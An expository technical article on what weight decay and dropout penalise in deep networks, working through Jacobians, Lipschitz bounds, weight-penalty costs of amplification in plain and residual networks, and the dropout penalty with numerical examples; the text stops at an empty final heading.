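# Weight decay and dropout: what they control and what they leave untouched about sensitivity to inputs

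## Weight decay, dropout and the ways to measure sensitivity to inputs

Weight decay and dropout are two ways of training a neural network to do better on data it has not seen. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds an offset called a bias, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures error on the training examples. A network with enough weights can bring that loss almost to zero and still do badly on new examples, a failure called overfitting. To counter overfitting, weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, while dropout switches off randomly chosen units (single entries of a layer's output) during training.

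A network with low error on ordinary test images can still be sensitive to its inputs, because a small change to an image can grow at each layer until the output changes a great deal. The claim to be tested is that weight decay controls the size of the weights, dropout controls co-adaptation (units that are useful only in combination with particular other units), and neither directly limits this layer-wise amplification. *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) makes this claim in almost the same words. The word "directly" matters because smaller weights also tend to amplify less, so weight decay may limit amplification indirectly.

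### The weight decay update

Write θ for the weights, α for the learning rate (the step size) and ∇f(θ) for the training gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights on the current batch of examples. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take their definition of weight decay from a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

Here λ is a small positive number, so a weight that received no gradient would fade exponentially towards zero. The other route to smaller weights is the L2 penalty, which adds (λ′/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The derivative of that extra term is λ′θ, and plain gradient descent on the penalised loss therefore takes the step

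θ ← θ − α(∇f(θ) + λ′θ) = (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇f(θ)

The two steps are identical when λ′ = λ/α, which is why many people use the two names interchangeably.

An L2 penalty and weight decay differ under Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's smoothed gradient by a running estimate of how large that gradient usually is. If the penalty is part of the loss, its contribution to the gradient, λ′θ, is divided in the same way. A weight whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger than another's then gets roughly a hundredth of the shrinkage. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of λ′ makes the penalty equivalent to weight decay for an optimiser that rescales the gradient unevenly across weights. Their alternative, AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate term that is not divided by Adam's estimate. On image classification it lowered test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2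 penalty.

Values of λ from different sources may not be directly comparable, because some sources multiply λ by the learning rate and others don't. The 2017 paper does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of AdamW that does, with a shrinkage term of αλθ, where α is the learning rate. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, so a weight with no gradient takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. A decay of 3.2 is usable in this version, though it would seem absurdly large under the 2017 convention.

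### Dropout and co-adaptation

Let h be the output of a layer and p the dropout rate. At each training step the method draws a random mask m, whose entries are 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the layer passes on

h̃ = (m ⊙ h) / (1 − p)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The division keeps the average right. At p = 0.1, a unit with value 1 sends on 0 one time in ten and 1.11 the rest of the time, which averages to 1. At test time the full network runs with no mask and no correction. The original version, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, had the correction at the other end: they dropped each hidden unit with probability 0.5 during training and halved its outgoing weights at test time.

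Hinton and colleagues used "co-adaptation" to mean a state in which a unit is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". Suppose one unit responds too strongly to a curved stroke, and a second unit has learned to subtract the excess. Their errors cancel on the training digits but may not on unfamiliar handwriting. If dropout removes each unit half the time, the two can no longer rely on each other, and training favours units that help whichever others are present.

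Hinton and colleagues' main evidence was test error. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout on the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. These runs used no weight decay but capped the squared length of each unit's incoming weights at 15, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement. The evidence about co-adaptation was weaker and relied on visual judgement. The researchers displayed 100 random first-layer features from a network trained with dropout and 100 from one trained without it. The dropout features looked like pen strokes, while the others were hard to interpret.

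Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing units, which are a large disturbance inside the network. This does not necessarily make the network tolerant of small changes to its input, which are what sensitivity concerns.

### The Jacobian as a product

The standard tool for following a small input change is the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs at one example. It takes a simple form when the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The slope of the ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so each unit acts as a gate that is either open or shut. For a network with three weight matrices,

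J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁

where D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which gates are open at input x. A deeper network has more factors. The biases do not appear, though they help to decide which gates open. Layer-wise amplification is what happens as this product accumulates from right to left.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. W stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, so its spectral norm is 3. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for W is √10 ≈ 3.16. It depends on the stretch in all directions, and its square divided by the input dimension is the mean squared stretch of a random direction,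 here 10/2 = 5.

Weight decay shrinks a weight matrix's Frobenius norm, which does not determine its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A 2×2 matrix with √5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches every vector by a factor of 2.24. One whose only nonzero entry is √10 stretches one direction by 3.16 and sends the perpendicular direction to zero. The squared entries sum to 10 in both matrices, so the L2 penalty is the same.

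The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For the map x → Wx it is the spectral norm, 3. For a whole network it is hard to compute, but the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an easily computed upper bound. Each weight matrix lengthens a vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and a gate can only set entries to zero, so the Jacobian at any input stretches a vector by at most the product of these norms. This limit holds at every point on the straight line between any two inputs, so it also bounds the ratio of output change to input change for that pair.

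The bound can be loose. Put ReLU gates after W, leave out the biases, and let the output be the first unit minus the second, which is a second layer V = (1, −1) with spectral norm √2. The product of the norms is 3 × 1.41 ≈ 4.24. Going through the gates gives the true figures:

| Gates open | Jacobian V D W | Its length |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| first only | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| second only | (−1, −2) | 2.24 |
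| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant is 2.24, a little over half the bound. W stretches the direction (1, 1) most, and when both gates are open the result is (3, 3), which V cancels completely. The Lipschitz constant depends on how the layers align as well as how large each one is, and a product of norms leaves out the alignment.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject use "gradient" and "sensitivity" to mean several things, and the small network above is enough to show how they differ. If its inputs point in every direction equally often, about 40% open both gates, 40% open neither and 20% open exactly one.

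Average sensitivity is the typical size of the Jacobian across examples, here about 1.02. Worst-case sensitivity is the most that a small input change can alter the output, relative to its size. At a single input this is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, and over all inputs it is the Lipschitz constant, here 2.24. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make the network err. It exploits the worst direction at one input, so a low average offers little protection if the worst case stays high.

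Two networks with the same average sensitivity can differ in how extreme their most sensitive examples are. Martnishn and Anderson measure this spread with the tail ratio, the 99th percentile of input-gradient size divided by the mean. In the small network, the tail ratio is 2.24/1.02, or about 2.2. Halving every gradient would halve both the mean and the 99th percentile, so the tail ratio would not change.

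The training gradient is a derivative with respect to the weights, and it can be zero while sensitivity to inputs is high. If the small network fits an example exactly under a squared-error loss, the training gradient for that example is zero, but a small change to the input may still move the output 2.24 times as far. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input can also be small when sensitivity is high. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the transposed Jacobian of the logits (the scores before they become probabilities) times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. On a confidently correct example that difference is nearly zero, so the gradient can be small even if the Jacobian is large. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses "Jacobian" differently, for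 derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

Normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain, complicate the product formula. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation over that batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Layer normalisation does the same across the units of a single example. In both cases, doubling the weights just before the normalisation leaves its output essentially unchanged, so shrinking those weights does not by itself make the network less sensitive.

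### How the two methods are used now

Weight decay is standard in the training of language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as the typical value. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of large Chinese models, lists the same value for runs on 32 and 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Those runs used an optimiser called Muon instead of AdamW for part of the network. Researchers seem to be moving away from the decay coefficient, though they still control the weights. *MuonGS* (2026) compares two Muon variants that control weight norms by other means and have no decay coefficient to tune.

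Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has usually made about one pass over its data. A model that rarely sees the same text twice has little chance to overfit, so preventing overfitting is not the main reason for using weight decay in these runs. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay in this setting lowered the training loss by changing the effective learning rate and kept training stable in the low-precision number format bfloat16, but had no regularising effect.

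Dropout is now rarely used in single-pass pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace its decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to the LLaMA models, whose developers report no dropout. They also pretrained BERT and two sizes of the Pythia language model (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without dropout. The models without it had lower loss and did better on the tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than leaving it out.

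Overfitting returns when models pass over the same text many times, a practice researchers have begun to study because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, restricted models to 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best decay was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2, about thirty times the usual value, for one of 1.4 billion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reduced a 257-million-parameter model's loss on held-out text from 3.88 to 3.42 by raising the decay and tuning the rest of the training recipe.

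Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated the effect better by holding the other settings fixed. They modelled the harm from repetition as an extra loss that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient of that term by about 70%. However, the batch-size experiments in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used decay of only 0.1 to 0.3, even with 8 to 112 passes over a billion tokens.

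Dropout also helps in this setting, though it seems to be an option under study rather than standard practice. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With the default decay of 0.1, it averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks. Decay of 0.5 raised that to 50.0%, and dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised it to 51.3%. A dropout rate of 0.5 in those layers was too high, and dropout in the attention layers stopped the held-out loss from rising but barely improved the benchmark scores. These are all measurements of loss and accuracy, which could improve without the model's Jacobian getting any smaller.

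## What weight decay charges a deep network for amplifying its input

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, so one way to measure how strongly it discourages amplification is to find the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can amplify its input by a given factor. This sum is much smaller in a deep network than in a shallow one, because the amplification can be spread across many layers, each of which needs only a slightly larger weight.

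### A chain of single weights

In the simplest deep network, each of L layers multiplies its input by one positive weight, with no biases or gates, so the network's gain s is the product of the weights. With two layers, the weights are a and s/a for some a. Their sum of squares, which weight decay penalizes, is a² + s²/a², and it is smallest at a = √s, where it equals 2s. For a thousandfold gain, the weights 1000 and 1 have a sum of squares of 1,000,001, while two equal weights of about 31.6 have a sum of 2,000.

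The general case follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The average of some positive numbers is at least the L-th root of their product (where L is how many there are), with equality only when all the numbers are the same. For the squared weights this gives

(w₁² + … + w_L²) / L ≥ (w₁² × … × w_L²)^(1/L) = s^(2/L)

so the smallest possible sum of squares is L × s^(2/L), which the chain reaches when every weight is s^(1/L).

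| Layers | Each weight, s = 1000 | Sum of squares, s = 1000 | Sum of squares, s = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 39.8 | 10 | 29.8 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 65.9 | 50 | 15.9 |

A chain with a gain of 1 already has a penalty of L, so the penalty for amplification alone is the difference in the last column. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 + (2 ln s)/L, and the difference tends to 2 ln s, which is 13.8 for s = 1000. The total penalty is higher for fifty layers than for ten only because the signal has to pass through forty more layers.

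In a deep network, the penalty grows roughly with the logarithm of the gain, so further amplification also adds little to it. Raising the gain from a thousand to a million adds 21 to the sum of squares in a fifty-layer network, compared with almost a trillion in a single layer.

The penalty for amplification matters only relative to how much the amplification improves the fit. Suppose the penalty is 0.00005 times the sum of squared weights (λ′ = 0.0001 in the earlier notation). A thousandfold gain then adds 50 to the loss of a one-layer chain and 0.0008 to that of a fifty-layer chain. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so better predictions can lower its loss by at most 2.3. That is too little to offset the penalty in the one-layer chain, but a tiny improvement would offset it in the fifty-layer chain.

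ReLU networks can even out their weights in the same way. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so a network can double one layer's weights and biases, halve the next layer's weights, and still compute the same function. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020) used this in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* to argue that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks. If a network with its scale spread evenly over n matrices doubles one of them and then evens out the weights again, its penalty grows by a factor of 4^(1/n). (The paper has 2^(1/n), which is the factor for the penalty's square root.) This factor approaches 1 as n grows, so they conclude that the penalty for added complexity disappears.

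That conclusion is too strong, because the factor multiplies a total that grows with n. If each matrix has a squared norm of 1, doubling the gain adds 1.49 to that total with ten matrices, 1.41 with fifty, and at least about 1.39 with any number. Weight decay does discourage amplification in a deep network, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the gain.

### The limit that weight decay does set

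The same inequality also works in weight decay's favour. A matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its Frobenius norm. If q is the average squared Frobenius norm per layer, then

Lipschitz constant ≤ product of spectral norms ≤ product of Frobenius norms ≤ q^(L/2)

Weight decay lowers q, which lowers an upper limit on how much the network can amplify any change to its input. The claim that weight decay leaves amplification alone therefore needs qualifying. But the exponent on q makes the limit very sensitive to q in a deep network. With fifty layers, the limit is about 0.00000003 when q is 0.5, exactly 1 when q is 1, and about 34 million when q is 2.

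A network that carries information in many directions can't keep q near 1. The 1000-by-1000 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has a squared Frobenius norm of 1000. Ten identity layers in a row have a gain of exactly 1, but the limit on their gain is 1000⁵, or 10¹⁵.

This limit can't be improved without knowing more than the Frobenius norms. The earlier 2×2 matrices had equal penalties and different spectral norms, and in large matrices the difference can be far greater. A 1000-by-1000 matrix in which all million entries are 0.0316 has the same penalty as the identity. But it has rank one, meaning that it keeps only the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and its spectral norm is 31.6, against 1 for the identity. Ten copies of the rank-one matrix in a row amplify that direction by 10¹⁵, which is exactly what the limit allows. The penalty is 10,000 for either chain. (With some optimisers,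 such as Muon, weight decay can act as a limit on the spectral norm itself.)

A ten-layer chain that only needs to amplify one direction a thousandfold can have much smaller weights than one that passes a thousand directions through unchanged. The table shows that ten layers can provide the thousandfold gain with a weight decay penalty of 39.8, which is about 250 times smaller than the penalty for passing the thousand directions through.

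### Directions cost more than gain

For a chain of matrices whose product is A, the smallest sum of squares is L × Σ sᵢ^(2/L), where the sᵢ are the nonzero singular values of A. Each direction pays the scalar price separately. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, takes this formula from Dai, Karzand and Srebro and expands it for large L:

L × rank(A) + 2 ln(s₁ × s₂ × …) + (2/L) × Σ (ln sᵢ)² + smaller terms

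The rank is the number of independent directions that A does not send to zero. Because it is multiplied by L, the rank accounts for most of the penalty in a deep chain. The sizes of the nonzero singular values first affect the penalty through the logarithm of their product, the pseudo-determinant. This product can be 1 even when one of the singular values is enormous.

Suppose A stretches one direction by a factor of 1000 and shrinks another by the same factor, so that the two cancel in the pseudo-determinant. With fifty layers, these two directions add 103.8 to the weight penalty, compared with 100 if A left both unchanged. As Jacot points out, neither the rank nor the pseudo-determinant bounds the largest singular value. Only the 1/L term in this expansion bounds it, and that term shrinks as the network gets deeper.

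Weight decay is also much better at removing a direction than at shrinking one. In a fifty-layer network, a direction with a gain of 0.001 still adds 37.9 to the penalty, while a direction with a gain of zero adds nothing. As a result, averaging two maps can raise the penalty even when it lowers the largest gain. For example, a map that keeps only the first of two coordinates has a penalty of 50 at this depth, as does a map that keeps only the second. Their average halves both coordinates, so its largest gain is smaller, but its penalty is 97.3.

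Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, proved that ReLU networks deeper than two layers also have this property if they have at least two inputs and two outputs. Two functions can each have a small minimum penalty while their average has a large one. The paper's results also extend the scalar table's dependence on gain to ReLU networks. Multiplying a network's whole function by 1000 multiplies its smallest possible penalty by 1000^(2/L), which is a million for one layer and 1.32 for fifty.

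### Bottleneck rank in ReLU networks

Counting directions is harder in a ReLU network because the Jacobian changes from input to input. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proposed two counts. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the input-output Jacobian at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which one piecewise linear function can reduce the input to k numbers and another can compute the output from those numbers alone. A function of fifty measurements that depends only on their sum and their maximum has a bottleneck rank of at most 2.

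Jacot proved that as the depth L grows, the smallest sum of squared weights divided by L tends to a value between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank, and conjectured that it equals the bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from an explicit construction. If the bottleneck rank is k, the first few layers compute k numbers from the input, the middle layers pass them on unchanged, and the last few layers turn them into the output. Each middle layer adds k to the sum, while the first and last layers contribute a fixed amount, so the sum divided by L tends to k as L grows.

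The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Jacot trained a 13-layer network of width 100 on 500 examples of a rank-4 function from 50 inputs to 50 outputs. The representations in the middle layers were approximately four-dimensional, and the squared weights summed to about 6 per layer. In the 2023 paper, Jacot trained networks of many depths on data with an optimal rank of 2. Among depths that gave the same rank, the sum of squared weights grew almost linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank of the middle weight matrices. Deeper networks had lower rank, and beyond 25 layers training failed and the weights went to zero.

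What does this imply for sensitivity? A gate can only lower a matrix's Frobenius norm, so the formula for linear chains gives a lower limit on the cost of the Jacobian at every input. Jacot writes it as

Σ sᵢ(J)^(2/L) ≤ q

where the sᵢ(J) are the singular values of the Jacobian. For the 13-layer network, with q of about 6, the largest singular value can be no more than 6^6.5, or about 114,000. Even if three other directions each have a gain of 1, the fourth could have a gain of about 1,260. Nothing suggests that the network amplified its input this much. The point is that the size of its weights did not rule it out.

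The 2023 paper describes in more detail how the cost depends on the Jacobian's size. The leading term, L × rank, is followed by a correction that does not grow with depth. Jacot proved that this correction is at least twice the logarithm of the Jacobian's pseudo-determinant at any input where the Jacobian has the full rank counted in the leading term. So weight decay penalises a large Jacobian in a ReLU network, but a network may be able to offset a steep direction with a flat one. Jacot hoped to show that the next correction controls the largest singular value, as it does for linear chains, but could not prove it.

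The preference for few directions can make the solution with the smallest weight decay penalty more sensitive to its input. Suppose the training data are 10,000 random points in a square with sides of length 1, and the correct output for each is the point itself. The identity map fits these data with a gain of 1 and uses two directions. If a network instead reduces its input to a single number, its outputs lie on one continuous curve, which must pass through all 10,000 points. The shortest such curve is about 71 units long. The input moves at most 1.41 units while the output travels the length of the curve, so the gain must reach at least 50 somewhere.

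Jacot proved both halves of this argument in general. In a deep enough network, the solution with the lowest penalised loss has rank approximately 1. But when the true rank is k, a rank-one function that fits N random examples has a slope somewhere that grows like N^(1−1/k). This seems to be more of a problem in theory than in practice. Jacot never saw gradient descent settle on a rank-one solution that fitted data of higher rank, and the depth at which such solutions have the lowest penalised loss increases with the number of examples. The 2023 paper suggests that these solutions are in narrow minima, which training with a large learning rate would tend to leave.

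### What residual connections change

In the chains so far, every layer needs nonzero weights to pass a signal on, and those weights add to the weight decay penalty. Most modern networks avoid this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A residual block with all its weights at zero passes its input on unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty.

The scalar calculation changes accordingly. With one weight w per block, each block multiplies its input by 1 + w. For a gain of s, each w needs to be only about (ln s)/L, and the sum of squares is about (ln s)²/L, which goes to zero as the network gets deeper. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, give this calculation as the intuition behind their results. If a block has two weights, u and v, it multiplies its input by 1 + uv. Both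 weights then have to be about the square root of (ln s)/L, and the total stays near 2 ln s however deep the network is. For a thousandfold gain:

| Layers or blocks | Plain chain | Residual, one weight per block | Residual, two weights per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,013.9 | 0.05 | 13.9 |

With one weight per block, the weight decay penalty on the blocks vanishes as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues proved a version of this for full residual networks and transformers with layer normalisation. If each feed-forward block has one weight matrix, a deep enough network can fit its training data almost perfectly while the sum of the squared weights in its blocks goes to zero. Their construction moves one training example at a time along a smooth path, using a long run of blocks for each. Their penalty leaves out the embedding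 layer, which first converts the input into the network's internal form, so in the limit only the penalty on the final layer remains.

Standard transformers have two matrices in each feed-forward block, so they belong in the last column of the table. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient that falls as depth increases. With a fixed coefficient, the penalty for amplification does not vanish. It is 2 ln s, the same amount that amplification adds in a plain chain to the penalty for carrying the signal.

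*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that weight decay favors using few directions even when identity layers incur no penalty, provided the penalty includes the embedding layer and the unembedding layer, which converts the result into the output. For linear residual networks with two-matrix blocks, in the limit of infinite depth and with the same coefficient on every matrix, each singular value σ of the network's overall linear map contributes exactly 2σ to the sum of squared weights if σ is at most 1, and 2(1 + ln σ) if it is larger.

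By this formula, the penalty is 2 for a direction with a gain of 1 and 15.8 for one with a gain of 1000, about eight times as much. In a plain chain of fifty layers, the larger gain raises the penalty by a factor of only 1.3. Residual connections therefore let a network keep many directions with little penalty, and they make amplification a larger share of the total.

The balance also depends on the weight decay coefficients. If the coefficient on the blocks is very small relative to those on the embedding and unembedding layers, the total penalty again becomes proportional to the rank. If it is very large, the total penalty approaches the sum of the singular values, so a gain of 1,000 is penalized a thousand times as much as a gain of 1. This is the only case in this theory where weight decay penalizes a deep network in proportion to its amplification, and people don't normally set the coefficients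 this way.

Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, studied leaky residual networks, which fall between plain and residual networks because their skip connections pass on only part of the signal. The weights must carry the rest, which adds a weight decay penalty roughly equal to the number of dimensions in the representation. When the skip connections passed on less of the signal, the trained networks jumped to a low-dimensional representation in the first layers and stayed there until near the end. Jacot and Kaiser say this structure is harder to observe in ordinary residual networks but could appear in them, because an ordinary residual network with very large outputs is mathematically equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs, and training with cross-entropy loss tends to keep increasing the outputs.

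### How loose the product bound is in practice

All of this concerns what weight decay permits. Trained networks may amplify much less, and measurements suggest that they do.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with observed behaviour for the convolutional layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They computed the bound by multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer. Then they took a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest ratio of output difference to input difference.

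| Network | Product bound | Largest ratio over a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.00732 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.0484 |

GoogLeNet's bound is large mostly because the network is deep. None of the 21 layers in the calculation stretches a vector by more than a factor of 7.7, and the typical factor is about 4.

The table exaggerates the gap, however, because two random photographs are far apart, and a network can be very steep around each image yet have a small average slope between them. Zou and colleagues therefore computed AlexNet's largest local stretch, the spectral norm of its Jacobian, at each of 500 images. The largest value was 1.44, about 200 times the ratio from pairs of images but still about 1/1,700 of the bound. They also found that only very small changes to an image produce a stretch of this size, and that the most sensitive direction varies greatly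 between images.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Successive layers are poorly aligned, as in the small two-layer network earlier, and ReLU gates and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) tend to bring two signals closer together. To see how much the gates matter, the team removed the ReLUs and repeated the test with pairs of images. The largest ratio rose about twelvefold for AlexNet, to 0.0908, and more than twenty-thousandfold for GoogLeNet, to 1,100, which is still billions of times smaller than the bound.

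The gap widens with depth and size. In *Some Intriguing Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) used the product of layer norms as an upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant and the largest Jacobian norm over a set of examples as a lower estimate. For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude on 200,000 ImageNet images. The upper estimate was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

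The true Lipschitz constant lies between the estimates, and Khromov and Singh argue that on realistic inputs it is close to the lower one. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a smaller network, ResNet18, had the largest Jacobian norms, and blended them into a million new inputs. The Jacobian norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. The search can't exclude a much steeper region far from any natural image, but it makes the upper estimate unlikely to be a useful guide to sensitivity on ordinary inputs. The comparison isn't possible for vision transformers, because standard attention multiplies functions of the input together and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

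Both estimates grew during training. In a small fully connected network of width 256, the lower estimate rose 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. At width 65,536, they rose 40-fold and 10-fold. Khromov and Singh set out to study networks without explicit regularisation, so these figures show the growth when no explicit penalty limits the weights. They don't show how much weight decay would have changed the Jacobian, because that requires comparing networks trained with and without it.

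Penalising the product of norms directly had mixed effects on robustness, which suggests that the product is not a good guide to sensitivity. Liu and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the product and a second term that favours sparse weights. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, against an attack that alters each image in ten steps to cause an error. With a maximum perturbation of 0.03, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 16.2% for the VGG16 network and from 2.0% to 3.0% for a wide residual network. With a maximum of 0.01, VGG16's accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the residual network's fell from 21.3% to 16.7%.

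## What dropout penalises in a deep network

Dropout adds no explicit term to the loss, but its random masks disturb the network's output, which usually raises the average training loss. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, call this increase the dropout penalty and define it as the loss averaged over all masks minus the loss of the full network. Unlike the L2 penalty, it depends on the training examples as well as the weights. It discourages sensitivity to the input only to the extent that such sensitivity increases the penalty.

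### The penalty in a linear model

Write q for the dropout rate from here on, because p will stand for a predicted probability. Take a linear model with output f = Σ wⱼxⱼ, target y and loss (f − y)², and apply dropout to its inputs. Each term wⱼxⱼ becomes 0 with probability q and wⱼxⱼ/(1 − q) otherwise. Its mean is still wⱼxⱼ, and its variance is

(wⱼxⱼ)² × (1/(1 − q) − 1) = (wⱼxⱼ)² × q/(1 − q)

The masks are independent, so the variances of the terms add up. The average squared error of a random output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, which gives

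average loss = (f − y)² + q/(1 − q) × Σ (wⱼxⱼ)²

The last term is the dropout penalty. The factor in front is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.11 at a rate of 0.1.

The input gradient of f is the list of weights. If every feature has a mean square of 1 over the training set, the average penalty is therefore proportional to the squared length of this gradient. In this special case, dropout penalises sensitivity directly and is equivalent to an L2 penalty.

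The equivalence fails when features differ in size. If we halve one feature in every example and double its weight, the product wⱼxⱼ doesn't change, so neither do the predictions or the dropout penalty. But the derivative of the output with respect to that feature doubles, and the L2 penalty on that weight quadruples.

Shrinking a feature and enlarging its weight to match could be a harmless change of units, like replacing feet with metres. It matters when the input changes we care about have a fixed size, as when an attacker may alter every pixel by the same amount. Suppose two features predict the target equally well, but one has a typical size of 1 and the other a typical size of 0.01. A weight of 100 on the small feature has the same dropout penalty as a weight of 1 on the large one, but 10,000 times the L2 penalty. Changing the small feature by 0.01 moves the output by 1, while the same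 change to the large feature moves it by 0.01.

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, proved that the penalty sets no general limit on the weights. For a single ReLU unit and any number C, they found a distribution of inputs of length 1 on which the unit's root-mean-square output is at most 1 although its weight vector is longer than C. These inputs are almost perpendicular to the weight vector. When the unit is active, its gradient with respect to the input equals the weight vector, so the penalty can be small while the gradient is arbitrarily large.

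### Splitting a unit into copies

Now apply dropout to a hidden layer, and let one hidden unit contribute a to the output, where its contribution is its activation times its outgoing weight. Under squared loss, its share of the penalty is q/(1 − q) × a². Replace the unit with k copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weight by k. Each copy contributes a/k, so the penalty becomes

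q/(1 − q) × k × (a/k)² = q/(1 − q) × a²/k

With a hundred copies, the penalty is a hundredth of what it was. The function is the same at every input, and so is its Jacobian. The penalty falls because dropout removes the copies independently, so their errors average out, whereas a change to the input moves all the copies together. Dropout therefore rewards redundancy, which need not lower sensitivity. (Weight decay has no such preference: dividing both the incoming and outgoing weights by √k gives the same function with the same sum of squares.)

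Redundancy of this kind appears in trained networks. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, fitted one-dimensional data with networks of 1,000 hidden units, starting from weights that ordinary training barely changes. With dropout, the units' incoming weights lined up along a few directions, which made many units near-copies. Training with the penalty instead of random masks had the same effect, but training with batches of two examples, which also adds noise, did not. When the targets came from a single unit, the incoming weights in the network trained with dropout pointed in only two directions.

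However, the curves that Zhang and Xu fitted with dropout also oscillated much less than those fitted without it. The penalty may explain why. Two units that contribute 10 and −9 have a combined output of 1 and, at a dropout rate of 0.5, a penalty of 181. Two units that contribute 0.5 each have the same combined output but a penalty of only 0.5. Large contributions that cancel at the training examples may not cancel between those examples, so penalising large contributions can make the function smoother. Dropout can lower sensitivity in this way only where the network was relying on cancellation.

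Very wide networks spread their output over so many units that the penalty almost disappears. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied networks whose output is an average over n units. They proved that as n grows, the penalty still affects training only if the learning rate shrinks like 1/n, which is impractically small, and dropout leaves only a bounded number of units active on average. At larger learning rates, dropout's only remaining effect is that each step updates a random subset of the units.

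### Scale and depth

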